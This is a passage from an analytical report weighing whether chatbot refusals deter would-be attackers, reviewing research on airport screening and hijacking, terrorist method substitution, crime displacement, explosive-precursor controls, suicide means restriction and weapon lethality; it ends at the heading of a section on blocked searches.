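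Suppose an attacker values a successful hijacking at 10 and counts failure as a loss of 5. With a 60% chance of success, the expected payoff is 6 − 2, or 4. If airport screening cuts the chance to 20%, the payoff falls to 2 − 4, or −2, and hijacking is no longer worth trying. If the same attacker values a successful kidnapping at 6, with the same loss from failure, a 50% chance of success gives an expected payoff of 0.5, so the attacker switches to kidnapping. The attacker would give up if that chance were only 40%, because the payoff would be −0.6.

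This model, often cited to explain why blocked attackers switch methods, predicts a switch only when the second-best method is more attractive than doing nothing. Making hijacking harder makes kidnapping more attractive relative to hijacking, but not relative to doing nothing. Researchers have to find out from evidence how attractive the second-best method is.

The model also implies that attackers consider a substitute worse than their original method, since otherwise they would have chosen it first. This is only slightly reassuring, because a hijacker may have wanted publicity or the release of prisoners, and a method that serves those aims less well can still kill more people.

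### Airport screening and the fall in hijackings

Hijacking is the best-studied case because passenger screening began suddenly. From January 5, 1973, U.S. airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. The United States had 124 hijackings or attempts between 1968 and 1972, but only 11 from 1973 to the third quarter of 1976.

Two studies from 1975 credited the new airport security with reducing hijackings, though Dugan and colleagues point out that neither tested this with systematic statistics. A fuller analysis came in 1978 with Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*. Landes estimated how hijackings had responded to the risk of arrest, the risk of prison and the length of sentences up to the end of 1972. He then used those estimates to forecast what would have happened without screening, and with the chance of arrest held at its 1972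 level. The forecasts ranged from 52 to 71 hijackings. On that basis, 41 to 60 hijackings didn't happen, or about four in five of those expected. (His conclusion puts the top of the range at 67.)

Hijacking might have been a fad that was dying out anyway, so Landes used hijackings in other countries to measure the fad's strength. He estimated that halving the fad's strength in its peak years would have cut American hijackings by 15% to 19%, while raising the chance of arrest from 45% to 80% would have cut them by 55% to 63%. His forecasts that allow for the fad are at the lower end of the range. Some of the decline may have been caused by a treaty that the United States and Cuba signed in February 1973, under which each country would punish or return hijackers.

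Landes also has a little evidence on unstable offenders, who matter here because several attackers who used chatbots had serious mental health problems. Courts sent 15 of the 60 hijackers caught before 1973 to mental institutions, and 2 of the 12 caught afterwards. If such people had ignored the new obstacle while others responded to it, their share should have risen. It fell from 25% to about 17%, though 12 people are far too few to be conclusive.

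Landes counted only hijackings, which is a major limitation here because someone who gave up hijacking for kidnapping would appear in the study as a success.

### Whether other attacks took their place

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks (those involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. They modelled several kinds of attack together, so that a change in one could show up in the others, and tested whether the number of each kind changed when a new policy began. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose. Stronger embassy defences similarly reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations.

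Enders's former university, the University of Alabama, went further in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, which reports that he found one-for-one substitution into other complicated operations such as kidnapping. If that is right, the premise that blocked attackers keep going is very well supported for transnational terrorists.

The evidence for substitution is uncertain, however, because the data are counts of incidents, and nobody followed particular groups from hijacking to kidnapping. Anything else that increased kidnapping in the mid-1970s would look like substitution. The two studies also cover different people. Many of Landes's hijackers were individuals who wanted a free trip to Cuba or a ransom, and they seem unlikely to have turned to political assassination when hijacking became harder. Attacks on diplomats also fell after the metal detectors were introduced,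 which simple substitution doesn't explain. Enders and Sandler found that some methods are complements, so discouraging one can discourage another.

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's later review, *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), dates most of the apparent switch to the three years after January 1973. It also describes a partial return of hijackings between 1978 and 1981, after hijackers found ways around the detectors. Some of these later hijackers were seeking asylum in Cuba. Attackers therefore took roughly five years to adapt, and security officials had to keep improving the detectors.

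For *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (2006), Lum, Kennedy and Sherley searched more than 20,000 works on terrorism and found only seven usable evaluations of counterterrorism measures, five of which dealt with airport security. Pooling their findings, they estimated that screening reduced hijackings by 6.3 per period (usually three months) and increased other attacks by 6.8. Both changes were statistically significant. The average across all the findings was a reduction of 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 2.91 to an increase of 1.00, so they could not rule out zero overall effect.

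Those numbers are averages of findings, not net counts of attacks, so they can't show that every prevented hijacking became another attack. Some findings cover particular methods, such as bombings, and others cover all incidents in which somebody died, so one attack can be counted several times. Enders and Sandler co-wrote three of the five studies, and four of the five relied mainly on versions of the same chronology of terrorist incidents. Lum and colleagues present the pooled figures only as illustrations. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's site for rating crime prevention programmes, rates airport screening "promising" for reducing hijackings, and notes that none of the studies covers security introduced since 2001.

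The evidence fits substantial substitution by terrorist groups much better than it fits none, but it is too crude to distinguish 50% substitution from 100%.

### Hijackers with and without a political cause

If determination makes people harder to stop, politically committed hijackers should have responded less to screening than hijackers who wanted money or transport. Dugan and colleagues tested this with data on 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003. Their main analysis covers about 826 attempts before 1986, for which they had fuller records. They classed a hijacking as terrorist if the hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands, and modelled the number of days until the next attempt.

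The authors report that the security measures of early 1973 reduced other hijackings but had no significant effect on terrorist ones. Converting their coefficients into percentages makes the result look less clear-cut:

| Hijackings | Number in the model | Change in the rate of new attempts after early 1973 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights from US airports | 265 | −80% | Yes |
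| Non-terrorist | 700 | −63% | Yes |
| Terrorist | 123 | −47% | No |

The best estimate for terrorists is a fall of nearly half, but with only 123 cases, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 76% to a rise of about 17%. The difference between terrorists and others is well within the range of chance (z = 0.78, when significance normally requires about 2), and the authors acknowledge that it gives their hypothesis only weak support. The study therefore shows that ordinary hijackers respond to obstacles, but leaves it uncertain whether committed attackers do.

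The kind of obstacle also matters. Tighter screening in 1972 did not reduce hijackings from American airports, but the metal detectors and police introduced in 1973 did. Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers noticed the detectors more easily, although the researchers couldn't separate the effects of several measures introduced so close together. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, found no discernible effect from international agreements. A written prohibition seems to do little unless people encounter it when they try to act.

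Successful hijackings also encouraged imitation. The next attempt tended to come sooner when recent hijackings had been close together and mostly successful. Dugan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by the sociologist Robert Holden that each successful American hijacking for transport led to 0.75 more attempts, and each successful hijacking for extortion to two more. The formula for the impact of a refusal omits this effect because it includes only the refused attacker's own harm. If mass shootings similarly inspire imitators, preventing one also reduces the expected number of later shootings.

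### Whether blocked attackers become more violent

Even when attackers switch methods, a refusal prevents harm if the substitute attacks do less damage. Research on hijackings suggests that substitutes may sometimes do more. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings did, and they think airport security may have increased the harm to people in some instances. In an article from the US National Science Foundation, Sandler also argues that when terrorists bypassed protected facilities and attacked people directly, there may have been fewer incidents but more suffering.

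Attackers could also keep the same target and use more force against it. Henda Hsu and David McDowall tested this for aviation and American diplomatic targets, using attacks from 1970 to 2001 to see whether extra security led to more attacks with at least one casualty other than the terrorists. According to the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017), they found that attacks on the protected targets did not become deadlier. This is good evidence against one kind of backfire, but it covers only the protected targets, so it can't show what happened at the places attackers chose instead.

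*Suicide attacks and hard targets*, however, finds in worldwide data from 1970 to 2016 that militants use suicide attacks more often against well-protected targets and succeed with them more often there. That study compares different targets, whereas Hsu and McDowall followed targets over time, so both results can be right. An organisation that has people willing to die can choose suicide attacks for the hardest targets, even if added protection does not always cause escalation.

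Research on the years after September 11, 2001, is similarly mixed. In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (2018), Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall expected stronger security inside the United States to push attacks onto American targets abroad, but found no support for that. However, in *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), they found that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23% to about 64%. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, the share rose by 18 percentage points.

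The share of attacks that are deadly can rise without any increase in deaths. Suppose 23 of 100 attacks are deadly, and security measures then deter 64 less serious attackers, none of whom would have killed anyone. The remaining 36 attacks still include 23 deadly ones, so the deadly share rises from 23% to 64%. Similarly, if chatbot refusals stop mostly half-hearted people, the remaining attackers will look more dangerous on average even though refusals made nobody more dangerous.

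### How often ordinary offenders switch

Ordinary crime gives a much more hopeful result, and there is far more of it to study. The criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder, such as better locks or redesigned streets. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises what they found:

| What offenders might change | Times researchers checked | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
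|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactic | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

In a subset of 13 studies that allowed a fuller calculation, less crime moved elsewhere, on average, than was prevented. Many offenders seem to stop instead. The European Crime Prevention Network's overview *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) says that offenders giving up and diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls beyond a measure's direct targets, often outweigh displacement.

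The 26% is the share of checks in which researchers saw signs of displacement, not the share of offenders who switched, so it doesn't mean that 74% of blocked offenders give up. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a fairly loose test. Researchers also miss offenders who move to another police district or to a crime that victims seldom report.

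The near tie between displacement and diffusion depends heavily on the checks on place. When police reduce crime on one street, nearby streets often benefit too, perhaps because offenders don't know where the extra policing ends. Without those checks, displacement appears in 28% of cases and diffusion in 17%. Websites have no equivalent of nearby streets, so the figures for tactics are probably a better guide to chatbots, but they rest on only 49 checks.

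Whether offenders switch methods depends largely on who they are. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that career criminals and people with addictions are more likely to switch than casual offenders. People who steal for money tend to look for other ways to get it, while people acting on emotion are less likely to switch once their situation changes. Offenders also prefer places and techniques they know, and even highly motivated ones need time to learn something new.

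School shooters only partly fit these categories. Their motive is often emotional and a beginner has no familiar alternative method, which suggests that an obstacle could deter them. But their months of preparation look more like a career criminal's persistence. Determined attackers have already kept going after an obstacle, so they should switch methods more often than the average shoplifter or burglar.

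### Explosive ingredients, vehicles and knives

Controls on explosive ingredients resemble chatbot refusals more than metal detectors do, because they interfere with preparation rather than with the attack itself. The European Union has restricted public sales of certain chemicals since September 2014. In 2019, EU lawmakers passed a stricter regulation, which took effect in February 2021 and also requires sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. In its preamble, the lawmakers credit the earlier rules with reducing the threat but call for stronger ones. They are judging the effect on access to chemicals, which leaves open whether people who couldn't get them attacked in some other way.

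In 2018, a committee of the US National Academies published a report on the same problem. It ranked chemicals by danger and compared the security benefits and economic costs of possible controls. The report was advice on which policy to choose, so it isn't evidence of how attackers responded to one.

European attackers turned to simpler weapons in these years. In 2016 and 2017, men drove vehicles into crowds in Nice, Berlin, London, Stockholm and Barcelona, and several attackers used knives. The timing is only weak evidence that restrictions pushed them away from bombs. The 2019 regulation came too late to have caused the shift. The earlier restrictions began in September 2014, the same month that a spokesman for the Islamic State group urged sympathisers in the West to attack with whatever they had to hand, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the two causes.

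Bombers still killed 32 people in Brussels in 2016 and 22 in Manchester in 2017, after the first restrictions. Many of the people who used knives may never have been able to build a bomb, in which case the restrictions didn't cause them to choose knives.

The Barcelona attackers are the clearest example of switching methods after losing one. In August 2017 their cell accidentally blew up the house where it was preparing explosives. Within a day, surviving members began attacking with vehicles and knives, and they killed 16 people. Losing their preferred method didn't stop them, but it may well have saved lives, since they had been preparing bombs for a much larger attack. Nobody can know how many people those bombs would have killed.

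A simpler method is not always less deadly. The truck driver in Nice killed 86 people, more than the Brussels and Manchester bombers combined. Knife attacks usually kill far fewer, but comparing average death tolls would exaggerate what controls achieve, because people who choose knives probably differ in skill and planning from people who build bombs. A fair comparison would follow attackers who wanted a bomb, failed to get the ingredients and then did something else. The Barcelona attack comes close to this, but it is only one case.

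This evidence is mostly relevant to H0, the term in the refusal formula for the harm from people who go ahead without the information they wanted. For someone who wanted help with a bomb, H0 is the harm they could do with a car or a knife, which is well above zero but usually less than a working bomb could do in a crowded place. Someone who already planned to use a knife, like the boy in Pirkkala, may have no simpler method to fall back on and may lose little technical information if a chatbot refuses.

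### How far this applies to chatbot refusals

The strongest evidence that blocked attackers keep going comes from terrorist organisations. They run campaigns, so they can move money and people from one method to another. The START terrorism research centre in Maryland describes an al-Qaeda cell in Turkey that found the US embassy too well defended in 2003 and attacked the British consulate instead. Fahey and co-authors studied 1,019 hijackings from 1948 to 2007 and found that organisational resources helped distinguish the 122 terrorist hijackings from the rest.

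A lone attacker has fewer resources and often only one plan, which should make switching methods harder. The sharp fall in non-terrorist hijackings after screening began gives some support to this idea. But most of those hijackers wanted transport or money rather than to kill people, so they are a poor match for someone planning a massacre. The attackers who used chatbots fall somewhere between ordinary hijackers and terrorists. They were isolated, like many ordinary hijackers, and had at least some of the terrorists' commitment.

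Obstacles also differ in how much risk they pose to the person who meets them. Someone who carried a gun to an airport checkpoint risked arrest, and from 1973 the authorities caught every hijacker in Landes's data. A refused chatbot user can usually just try again. In the rational-choice model, C is close to zero for a refused question unless the company bans the user or calls the police. A refusal should therefore deter far fewer people than a metal detector did, and Landes's figure of four in five would be far too high an estimate of the share who give up.

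Switching to another source of information is also easier than switching crimes. A hijacker who turned to kidnapping needed a new target, a hiding place and different skills. A user who leaves a chatbot for a search engine keeps the same plan and changes only where the information comes from, so rates of displacement between crimes probably understate how often refused users look for another source. A checkpoint also stops a weapon on every flight, while an attacker who has found an answer once can keep it.

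Refusals may have one advantage over metal detectors. A hijacker who met a metal detector already knew how to hijack a plane, whereas a person asking a chatbot for help may not know how to carry out the plan, or which questions to ask elsewhere. If the next source is harder to use, that person still faces an obstacle after the refusal. An attacker who can't get past it may switch to a simpler weapon, as the Barcelona cell did, so a refusal could reduce the number of deaths even if it doesn't prevent the attack.

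Obstacles have made at least some offenders stop in nearly every setting where researchers could count them, so the literal premise that every refused attacker keeps going (**g** = 0) is hard to defend. But **g** could easily be small for people set on killing, especially if they belong to a group. The hijacking data are compatible with anything from a large response among committed attackers to none, and the studies of burglary and street crime mostly concern people much less committed to going ahead.

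## What happens when a lethal means becomes harder to reach

Suicide researchers have measured substitution better than criminologists have, because many countries record each suicide along with the method. When a common method disappears, researchers can compare the fall in deaths by that method with any rise in deaths by other methods. The criminologist Ronald Clarke began studying suicide in the mid-1980s because he hoped to show that blocked offenders do not simply switch to another crime, according to Lester in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*. Clarke reasoned that if an obstacle could stop people from killing themselves, it should also stop most criminals, who are usually less motivated.

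Clarke's reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to people planning a massacre, who may be strongly motivated. Suicide is a better comparison than car theft because it is a strongly motivated act.

### Why fewer people can die even if everyone switches

Suppose that 100 people use a method that kills 80% of those who try it, so 80 die. If the method disappears and all 100 switch to one that kills 30%, 30 die. If only half of them switch and the rest stop, 15 die. In general:

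**Deaths prevented = N × (L₁ − s × L₂)**

Here N is the number of people who would have used the original method, L₁ is the share of them it would have killed, s is the share who switch to another method, and L₂ is the share of switchers who die. In the example, restriction prevents 50 deaths if everyone switches and 65 if half do.

A fall in suicides therefore doesn't prove that anyone gave up, since people may have tried something else and survived. This seems to have happened in Samoa. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* reports that suicide deaths there rose when one pesticide arrived and fell when it was banned, while suicide attempts did not follow this pattern. In the refusal formula, Samoa would have an s close to 1 and an Hs far below Hc. This is evidence against the premise that the substitute is as useful, but it provides little evidence about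 the premise that blocked people keep going.

Whitmer and Woods, in *Analysis of the Cost Effectiveness of a Suicide Barrier*, applied the same logic to the Golden Gate Bridge, where about 30 people a year were killing themselves. They assumed that everyone the barrier stopped would attempt suicide in another way, and still found that it would save lives because the other methods were less lethal. Economists have not agreed on a figure for s. *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions* describes three studies that used different values. Whitmer and Woods assumed that everyone switches, another study that few people do, and the third that nobody does.

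The arithmetic is less reassuring for attacks on other people. If half of the 100 suicidal people stop, at most 50 can die, even if the substitute kills everyone who uses it. But an attacker's substitute can kill more people than the original method would have, so total deaths could rise even if half of the attackers stop.

### Britain's change from toxic coal gas

British homes once used coal gas, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide in the 1960s and 1970s. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides were increasing in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

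They concluded that blocking opportunities does not cause displacement, even for deeply motivated acts. That conclusion is too strong. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that from 1960 to 1971 gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell, but suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups.

How much switching the British figures suggest depends on which years one compares. Lester gives Clarke and Mayhew's counts for a longer period:

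| Suicides in England and Wales | 1958 | 1977 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic gas | 2,637 | 8 | −2,629 |
| All other methods | 2,661 | 3,936 | +1,275 |
| Total | 5,298 | 3,944 | −1,354 |

If every extra suicide by another method was by someone who would otherwise have used gas, switching cancelled 48% of the benefit. For 1963 to 1975, the same calculation gives only about 12%. Most of the rise in other methods came before 1963, by which time gas suicides had fallen by only about 350, so switching can't explain most of that rise.

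Unemployment may explain some of the rest. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that suicides by methods other than gas closely followed unemployment between 1955 and 1980 (a correlation of 0.88). This may be a coincidence, since two series that both rise over the same decades often correlate. But if unemployment was pushing suicides up, fewer people switched from gas to other methods than the raw counts suggest.

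The results from other countries are less impressive. Lim and colleagues, in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, report that overall suicides fell by 33% in England and Wales between 1962–63 and 1970–71 but by only 10% in Scotland between 1962 and 1975. According to Lester, Clarke and Mayhew (1989) argued in *Crime as Opportunity* that an underlying rise in suicide had hidden the benefit in Scotland and the Netherlands. Lester himself found signs of switching to other methods in the Netherlands but none in Scotland, although Lim and colleagues estimate that Scottish suicides by other methods rose by 57%.

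Lim and colleagues compared 13 countries that made their gas less toxic and found that suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three. Their review also covers pesticides, car exhaust and medicines. According to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, the review found a median fall of 1.18 per 100,000 people in suicides by the restricted poison, but only 0.09 in suicides overall. The middle half of the overall results ranged from a fall of 2.22 to a rise of 1.65, so other influences on suicide could easily hide a benefit of the expected size. Britain is the most famous example partly because so many suicides there involved gas that removing the toxic gas visibly changed the national total.

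### People stopped at the Golden Gate Bridge

National counts don't track individuals, but in *Where Are They Now?* (1978), the psychologist Richard Seiden traced 515 people whom police or others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, and about 5% had died by suicide.

This is the most direct evidence in the field that blocked people often give up, and it suggests that g can be large even among people who reached the railing. Some of them may have attempted suicide again and survived, though, and 5% is many times the rate in the general population. The people who were stopped may also have been more hesitant than those who jumped. The most important difference from the chatbot case is that another person intervened, and many of those stopped presumably received psychiatric care afterwards, while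 a refused chatbot user may get neither.

The usual explanation for such results is that the most dangerous period passes. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* describes suicidal crises as usually short and adds that people tend to prefer particular methods, so a delay may be enough to save someone. A delay can also only postpone a death, which would look like a success in a study with a short follow-up. Seiden's follow-up was long enough that postponement is an unlikely explanation for most of the 515.

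### Toronto's barrier and the pooled evidence

In 2003, Toronto finished a barrier on the Bloor Street Viaduct, which then had the second-highest number of suicides of any bridge in the world, after the Golden Gate. *Effect of a barrier at Bloor Street Viaduct on suicide rates* (Sinyor and Levitt, 2010) compared the nine years before construction with the first four years after it. *Did the suicide barrier work after all?* (Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues, 2017) compared the 11 years before with the 11 years after. Both studies adjusted their counts for population.

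| Suicides per year by jumping | Before and after, 2010 study | Before and after, 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Bloor Street Viaduct | 9.3 → 0 | 9.0 → 0.1 |
| Other bridges | 8.7 → 14.2 | 9.6 → 10.0 |
| Buildings | 38.5 → 42.7 | 38.1 → 41.2 |
| All jumping in Toronto | 56.4 → 56.6 | 57.0 → 51.3 |

Four years after the barrier went up, deaths at the viaduct had stopped, but deaths at other bridges had risen by more than half and the city's total had not changed. This looked like a clear case of substitution. After 11 years, the increase at other bridges had almost vanished.

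Sinyor and colleagues think news coverage contributed to the early increase. Newspapers and magazines published 207 articles about suicide and the viaduct between 1998 and 2003, some of which included the argument that people would find another way to die. Each extra article was associated with about 1% more suicides from bridges and about 0.6% fewer from buildings in the following year. The number of articles had no significant relationship with suicides by jumping overall, so the coverage may mostly have affected where people jumped.

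The later study is more encouraging than the first but still inconclusive. Jumping deaths fell by 10%, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), while suicides by all other means fell by 16%, so jumping deaths might have fallen without the barrier. Deaths by jumping from buildings rose slightly while most other suicides were falling, possibly because some people went to a building instead of the viaduct, though Toronto also gained many tall buildings in those years.

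Evidence from other cities is mixed on whether a barrier at one bridge reduces the total number of jumping suicides. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* describes a bridge in Auckland where the authorities removed a barrier in 1996 and installed a better one in 2003. Suicides at the bridge rose from 1.0 to 3.2 a year after the removal and stopped after the new barrier went up. This is strong evidence that the barrier worked at the bridge, but the number of jumping suicides across Auckland did not change. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* finds that jumping suicides across the Australian state of Victoria were 65% below the expected level after a barrier went up on Melbourne's West Gate Bridge.

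Too, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides*, pooled the results from 16 such sites. Where officials restricted access without adding other measures, they found:

| Suicides | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the site itself | −91% | −96% to −79% |
| At nearby sites of the same type | −1% | −28% to +38% |
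| At other places of a different or unspecified type | +19% | −10% to +58% |
| By the same method, anywhere in the study area | −23% | −35% to −8% |
| By all methods | −3% | −17% to +14% |

An earlier analysis of six studies, by some of the same researchers, had found a 44% increase at other jumping sites. With more data, that increase disappeared for nearby sites of the same type. We can learn very little from the figure for all suicides, because well-known sites account for only about 1% of suicides in Australia. Even a barrier that saved everyone might not visibly change a total that varies by several per cent anyway.

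Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, assessed 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies and rated 12 of the reviews critically low in quality. Ten reviews on jumping drew on only 22 studies in total, so the same few bridges recur across them. Steeg and colleagues still conclude that barriers probably reduce suicides, and describe the evidence on switching as varied.

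### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

In 1995, Sri Lanka had 47 suicides per 100,000 people, one of the highest rates in the world, and most of them involved pesticides. The government restricted the most toxic products in 1995 and 1998. A University of Bristol summary of research by David Gunnell and colleagues reports that the suicide rate had halved by 2005, with 19,800 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years.

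A second round of bans, phased in from 2008 to 2011, allows a closer look at switching to other methods. Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, projected the 2001–2010 trend forward and compared it with what happened. In 2015, there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected and 495 fewer suicides overall. Their table shows 394 more deaths by other methods than expected, though the text gives 645. The figures don't add up exactly because the researchers fitted each model separately, but they suggest that deaths by other methods offset around half of the benefit.

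Hospital records show that some people switched to medicines after the bans. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) covers 79,780 patients who had deliberately poisoned themselves and were seen at ten hospitals between 2002 and 2019. After the bans, the share who had taken pesticides fell from 45.5% to 27.5%, while the share who had taken medicines doubled. The death rate among all these patients fell from 6.5% to 1.7%.

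Better treatment probably explains part of that fall, since death rates were already declining. Hospital figures leave out people who die at home. But the death rate for pesticide poisoning dropped abruptly when the bans took effect. *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka*, a 2025 analysis of hospital admissions, also found that deaths from other poisons did not rise enough to offset the decline.

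Sri Lanka later restricted four much less toxic pesticides for unrelated reasons. Noghrehchi and colleagues found that self-poisoning did not fall afterward, and estimated that the death rate among people who took pesticides roughly doubled. They can't be sure why, but removing less dangerous options may have left people with more dangerous ones. Overly broad chatbot refusals could backfire in the same way.

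The benefit of restricting a product depends on how many suicides involved it. Rubbo and colleagues, in *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)*, summarise earlier research in which overall suicides fell in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Colombia after pesticide restrictions but stayed the same in India. Results in richer countries, where pesticides usually account for fewer suicides, were mixed.

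### Whether the weapon changes the outcome of an assault

Criminologists have debated a similar question since at least the 1950s, when Marvin Wolfgang suggested that few killers would have been stopped by the lack of a gun because they would have used another weapon. The legal scholar Franklin Zimring tested the idea in 1968 with Chicago police records. Gun attacks were about five times as likely to kill as knife attacks, although many of the knife attackers seemed just as serious, judging by where and how often they stabbed. Zimring argued that many attackers have no settled intention to kill, so whether the victim lives depends heavily on the weapon.

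One objection is that people who most want to kill may choose guns. Zimring tried to answer it in 1972 by comparing shootings with guns of different calibre (roughly, bullet diameter), and found that those with larger-calibre guns were fatal about twice as often. Philip Cook studied robberies, where the offender usually wants money, and found that those with guns were about three times as likely to end in a death as those with knives.

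Anthony Braga and Cook studied calibre in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury in Criminal Assaults* (2018), using detectives' files on shootings in Boston from 2010 to 2014. The odds that the victim died were 2.3 times as high with a medium-calibre gun as with a small-calibre one, and 4.5 times as high with a large-calibre one. The number and location of the wounds did not differ much by calibre, which suggests that the shooters with larger-calibre guns were not simply more determined or accurate. They estimate that Boston would have had about 40% fewer gun homicides if all the shooters had used small-calibre guns.

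That estimate assumes that shooters would have behaved the same way with smaller guns. Someone set on killing might fire again, and the guns were not assigned at random. But if the estimate is even roughly right, an obstacle can prevent many deaths even when it stops no attacks.

Studies of whole populations provide weaker evidence. Lester found that American regions with more gun ownership had more gun homicides and no fewer homicides by other means. If people without guns simply killed in other ways, regions with fewer guns should have had more of those other homicides. These were mostly simple correlations that did not control for other differences between places, and people in dangerous areas may buy guns because of the danger. Lester also compared states by the strictness of their handgun laws and found no statistically significant relationship with homicide.

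Evidence about mass shootings is even weaker. Since 2018, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has reviewed studies of gun laws in *The Science of Gun Policy*. It finds limited evidence that banning high-capacity magazines reduces mass shootings, and rates the evidence on most other laws, including assault weapon bans, as inconclusive. Mass shootings are rare and researchers define them differently, so a law could prevent a worthwhile share of them without producing a clear statistical result.

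Australia, the best-known case, had 13 mass shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years up to 1996. That year it tightened its gun laws and bought back hundreds of thousands of guns, and it had no more shootings on that scale until 2018. Such a long gap would have been unlikely if the earlier rate had continued, but the rate may have fallen for other reasons, and two gunmen still killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025.

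The assault research mostly concerns fights, robberies and street shootings, in which the attacker often acts quickly and stops after one or two wounds. Someone who has planned to kill as many people as possible won't stop there. The weapon still affects how many people die, but Zimring's point about unsettled intentions applies less to such an attacker.

### When only the knowledge of a method spreads

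A chatbot refusal withholds information rather than removing something physical, as a barrier or a ban does. A few suicide studies are closer to the chatbot case because the method was always physically available and only people's knowledge of it changed.

The psychiatrist Peter Marzuk and colleagues studied suicides in New York City after a best-selling suicide manual appeared in 1991. In the following year, deaths by one method the book recommended rose from 8 to 33, while the total number of suicides hardly changed. Most of these people had apparently intended to die anyway, and the book affected which method they used.

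Taiwan fared worse from 1999 to 2006, when a new suicide method involving ordinary goods people could already buy became popular and killed 5,463 people. *Suicide epidemics* examines this period and two others in which a new method became popular. Across the three periods, with men and women counted separately, overall suicide rates rose in five of six comparisons, almost entirely because of the new method. Other causes of suicide may also have been rising, but if people had only been switching methods, deaths by older methods should have fallen by about as much as deaths by the new one rose.

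Germany is a weaker example. *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet negatively impacted suicide* reports that suicides by one type of method nearly tripled there between 2007 and 2015, as an earlier decline in overall suicides stopped. The timing fits the spread of information online, but these trends can't show what the people who died had read.

So knowledge of a method sometimes increases deaths even when people can already get the physical means. In all these cases, the information reached many people who hadn't thought of the method. A chatbot user who asks for help with a particular plan has usually thought of it already, so a refusal can withhold only the details.

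### Which attackers the comparison fits

In 2018, the FBI researchers James Silver, Andre Simons and Sarah Craun published a study of 63 people who had carried out shootings in public or crowded places in the United States. Like the people in the suicide studies, nearly half had had suicidal thoughts or shown suicidal behaviour beforehand. If their wish to attack came and went along with their wish to die, an obstacle on a bad day could prevent an attack, just as a barrier on a bridge can prevent a suicide.

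Being suicidal could also make an attacker harder to stop, because someone who expects to die has little reason to fear arrest. In the same FBI study, about three-quarters of the attackers whose planning time investigators could establish had planned for at least a week. A delay of a few hours can last longer than a suicidal crisis, but not longer than months of planning. A long plan does give a person more chances to change their mind, and a refusal might occasionally contribute to that, but the suicide studies provide no estimate of how often.

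A barrier that stops 99 people out of 100 has saved lives, but a chatbot that refuses the same user 99 times and then answers may have protected nobody from that user, because the user can keep the answer.

Coverage also matters. Britain's new gas reached every home on the network, and householders couldn't buy the old kind from a competitor. A refusal by one company is more like the bridge barrier in Toronto, which left other bridges within walking distance. Even there, deaths at the other bridges did not rise in the long run, perhaps because people had been drawn to the one with the barrier. But most people probably care less about where they get a fact than suicidal people care about where and how they die.

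The comparison works best for a lone, suicidal person who is still undecided and whose plan depends on something they don't know how to do. A refusal might delay such a person until the crisis passes, or leave them with a less deadly method. The comparison is especially strong if the person asks shortly before acting and has little time to look elsewhere.

The comparison with restricting access to suicide methods works badly for someone who already has a gun and knows how to use it, because a refusal takes away nothing the attack requires. It also works badly for a trained attacker or an organised group. The teenager who plans for months, like the boy in Pirkkala, is somewhere in between. He may waver as suicidal people do, but the chatbot would have to refuse every time he asked.

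## Blocked searches and closed platforms: how many users go elsewhere

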